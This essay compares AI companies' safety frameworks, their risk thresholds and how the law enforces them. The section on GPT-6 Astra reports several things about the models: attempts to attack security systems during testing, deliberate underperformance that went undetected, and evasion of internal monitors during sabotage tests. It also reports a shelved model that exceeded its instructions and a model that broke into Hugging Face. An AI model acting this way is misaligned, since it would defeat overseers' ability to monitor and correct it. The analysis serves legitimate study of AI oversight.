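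OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework is much less precise about safeguards, which have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about this version, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify any level of assurance and so don't commit OpenAI to much.

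An internal OpenAI committee judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders have trouble finding out even who does the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

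Google DeepMind says that a model which reaches one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, brings a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the graders found no definition of those terms. DeepMind gave better reasons than most companies for how tightly it would guard its models against theft. For misaligned models, however, it called its thresholds exploratory and wrote that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". DeepMind therefore had no standard for the danger that worries Yudkowsky most.

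### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's promise to pause could therefore apply to one model and not to another that is equally dangerous, depending on how far behind its rivals were.

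According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "ambitious but achievable", and a Risk Report every three to six months. If a model becomes able to automate AI research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals. It says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, but that they are "no hard commitments".

Some of the goals are to complete safety work, not to bring the remaining risk down to a set level. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these, which were to launch some very ambitious research projects and to write an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but a company could do both and still have a dangerous model.

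The old promise was weaker than it sounded, though, because Anthropic never defined the "acceptable levels" of risk and could have avoided a pause by deciding that the level was acceptable. Anthropic has also continued to slow down when it chooses to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. Anthropic (2026) calls the whole policy "voluntary".

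Outsiders may be able to check more than before. Since April, the trust that oversees Anthropic has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate sections on how to choose reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. Reviewers can use that access to test Anthropic's reasoning, but they can't judge whether the risk is low enough unless Anthropic says how low it has to be.

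The table compares OpenAI's policy of April 2025, Anthropic's since its rewrite and DeepMind's as the graders found it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | High or Critical capability | Thresholds such as automated AI research | Critical Capability Levels |
| What counts as enough | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no number | For automated research, pursuing goals that are "no hard commitments" | No criteria for misaligned models |
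| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal committee | The company, with outside reviews that its trust can request | Little detail |
| What happens on failure | No release; at Critical, "halt further development" | No promise to pause without a significant lead | No firm promise to stop |

OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest of the three, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it writes itself.

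### How the frameworks scored

Graders at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk, scored every company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria come from a scheme based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them. These four areas count equally. A company gets more credit for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider".

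Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot without developing anything new.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. xAI specified an amount of harm for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, but not for loss of control. No company set a limit on how often safeguards against misuse could fail, such as "fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed". The companies did even worse on measures to show that a model won't escape human control, with a median score of 6%.

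The exact scores don't deserve much weight. The graders judged companies by what they had written, so a company could get credit for a threshold that was far too high, or for a promise it later broke. xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Other graders rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly above DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It graded Anthropic on its old policy rather than its new one.

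None of this affects the finding about risk tolerance, because anyone can read the twelve policies and see that the probabilities aren't there.

### When a rival's carelessness counts

Some companies allow themselves to do less if a competitor does less. OpenAI's framework lets it weaken its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that weakening its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's old policy had a similar clause, and Meta said it would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

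Such a clause can make sense for misuse risks. If terrorists can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may only send them to the rival.

Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weaker makes much less sense for loss of control, because each company's AI adds its own risk of going rogue. Suppose a careful company's model has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the total is 10.9%. If the careful company relaxes until its own risk is 9%, it is still more protective than its rival, but the total rises to 18.1%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, as long as the company doesn't interpret "meaningfully" too loosely.

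OpenAI also makes this kind of comparison in ordinary decisions. Whenever its committee judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The conditions above, including the public announcement, apply only to the special clause, so a rival's carelessness could influence an ordinary decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

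Ziosi and colleagues have criticised companies for using such different baselines, and OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem. To decide whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a new model can't look harmless just because last year's was also dangerous. OpenAI uses this fixed baseline to decide when it needs safeguards, but a moving one to decide how strong they should be.

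### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities under its framework. It concluded on 1 September that Astra did have them, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer running it. OpenAI nevertheless decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, partly because it restricted what people could do with the model. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first, followed by people who defend computer systems.

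The announcement reports several test results but doesn't say what score would be adequate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, an attacker who tried ten unrelated tricks would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards if refusals fail, including systems that look for misuse and can block it. Readers can't tell whether 91.5% was more than enough, barely enough or simply the best OpenAI could do.

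OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so it's unclear how reassuring Astra's result is. If Astra had made no attempt in 20 independent tests, for instance, OpenAI could be 95% confident only that its rate of attempts under those conditions was below about 14%.

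OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which counts against the release. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI points out that this happened mostly when testers had asked for it, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall.

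That is a fair defence of this particular model, but it shows a weakness in capability thresholds, which work only if a company can tell what its model can do. OpenAI's framework already treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. Under the framework, if a model might be deliberately underperforming, the company should find a way round this or assume the worst plausible result. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into the company Hugging Face that summer, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

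It isn't clear that OpenAI kept its promises about Critical models. In April 2025 it said it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision on 18 August, but two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the existing thresholds. None of the posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November announces a new framework.

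*Path to Astra* says that safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions. OpenAI could call this the missing standard, but it published the standard on the same day that it said Astra had passed, so nobody outside the company could have used it to predict the decision. External testers attacked the safeguards, but OpenAI alone decided that the results were good enough.

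### The model OpenAI held back

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had then made the opposite decision and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes did things its instructions didn't permit.

In this case, the model was judged on its behaviour rather than its capability. OpenAI's framework allows this, since a model can be argued to be safe if it consistently follows instructions that rule out severe harm. But "reliably" is no more precise than "sufficiently", and because the tests were internal, outsiders couldn't see how close the model came to passing.

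Outsiders can't check a decision to hold a model back, but this matters less than it would for a decision to pass one, because a company has little reason to invent a failure that keeps its product off the market and plenty of reason to pass a model too easily. The decision is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence that it would stop every model that ought to be stopped. The public hears about a shelved model but may never learn that a released one should have failed. OpenAI also continued with other models in the same series, and published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

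### A shared limit without a number

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

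They want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. This would be a real test, given what OpenAI found about Astra. If a more capable model were harder to monitor, its developer would have to solve that problem before going further.

OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between ten equally likely pieces. Lower is better. If a model gives a text of n pieces the probability P, its perplexity is

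P<sup>−1/n</sup>.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies whose models divide text differently. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a one in a million chance. If one divides the sentence into six pieces and the other into three, their perplexities are 10 and 100, although they predicted it equally well. Companies could correct for this by counting letters instead of pieces, but they would also have to agree on which texts to use.

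InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. He also accepts that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous while its perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI would therefore use other tests as well. It has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

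### What the law adds

Governments mostly require companies to write their own standards rather than meet a particular one. California's SB-53 makes large developers publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. It remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, for example, would be hard to enforce because the state would have to show that the risk was too high by a standard the company never stated.

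The fine may also be too small to change a company's behaviour. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring costs about 20% as much as the computing it monitors. A company that spent $100 million on that computing would pay about $20 million to keep a promise to monitor it, but at most $1 million in fines for breaking that promise once. Bad publicity might deter companies more than the fine does.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to promise less. Some now keep separate documents for legal purposes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, which the graders found less comprehensive than its main policy. If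 companies keep their most ambitious promises out of the legal document, the state may not be able to enforce them.

The European code has stricter written requirements. A company that signs it must set criteria in advance for how much *systemic risk* (roughly, danger that could affect society as a whole) it would accept from a model, and go ahead only if the model meets them. The company must also give its framework to the EU's AI Office, so at least one outsider reads it. But the company still chooses the criteria, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

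In the United States, New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, the White House persuaded six technology companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. No court can enforce the accord. Outside auditors could still be useful because they can check whether a company follows its own rules, but those checks don't establish whether the rules are strict enough.

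### Compared with older industries

Regulators of dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors usually combine a size of harm with a probability. OpenAI and xAI have stated only the size. OpenAI counts "thousands" of deaths as severe harm. If that means 5,000, the British limit for industrial accidents, extended as described earlier, would allow a 1 in 500,000 chance of such harm a year, and the Dutch nuclear rule would allow 1 in 25 billion. For the 100 deaths in xAI's policy, the British limit would be 1 in 10,000 a year.

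No AI company could show that it met the stricter of these limits, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would be far higher than the limit itself. That may be one reason companies don't publish a number, but publishing one would be useful even if it were embarrassing. If a company admitted to accepting a 1% yearly chance of killing 5,000 people, that risk would be 5,000 times the extended British limit. Voters could then debate whether the benefits justified it. They can't have that debate about "sufficiently minimize", because people who disagree completely about the tolerable risk can all accept the phrase.

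OpenAI's wording is closest to the British rule that a company must keep a risk as low as reasonably practicable, but its framework lacks the upper limit on risk that British regulators add. OpenAI's leaders could therefore decide that they had done everything they could and call the result sufficient.

AI companies could adopt some of the older industries' habits without first estimating the chance of extinction. They could set limits on failures they can count, as nuclear regulators did when they considered a goal for damage to a reactor's core. OpenAI already aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. It could also state how often the monitors may miss a planted attack, how many times a year a model may get out of its test environment, and what the company will stop doing if either limit is exceeded. Outside auditors could check limits like these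 without deciding what "sufficiently" means.
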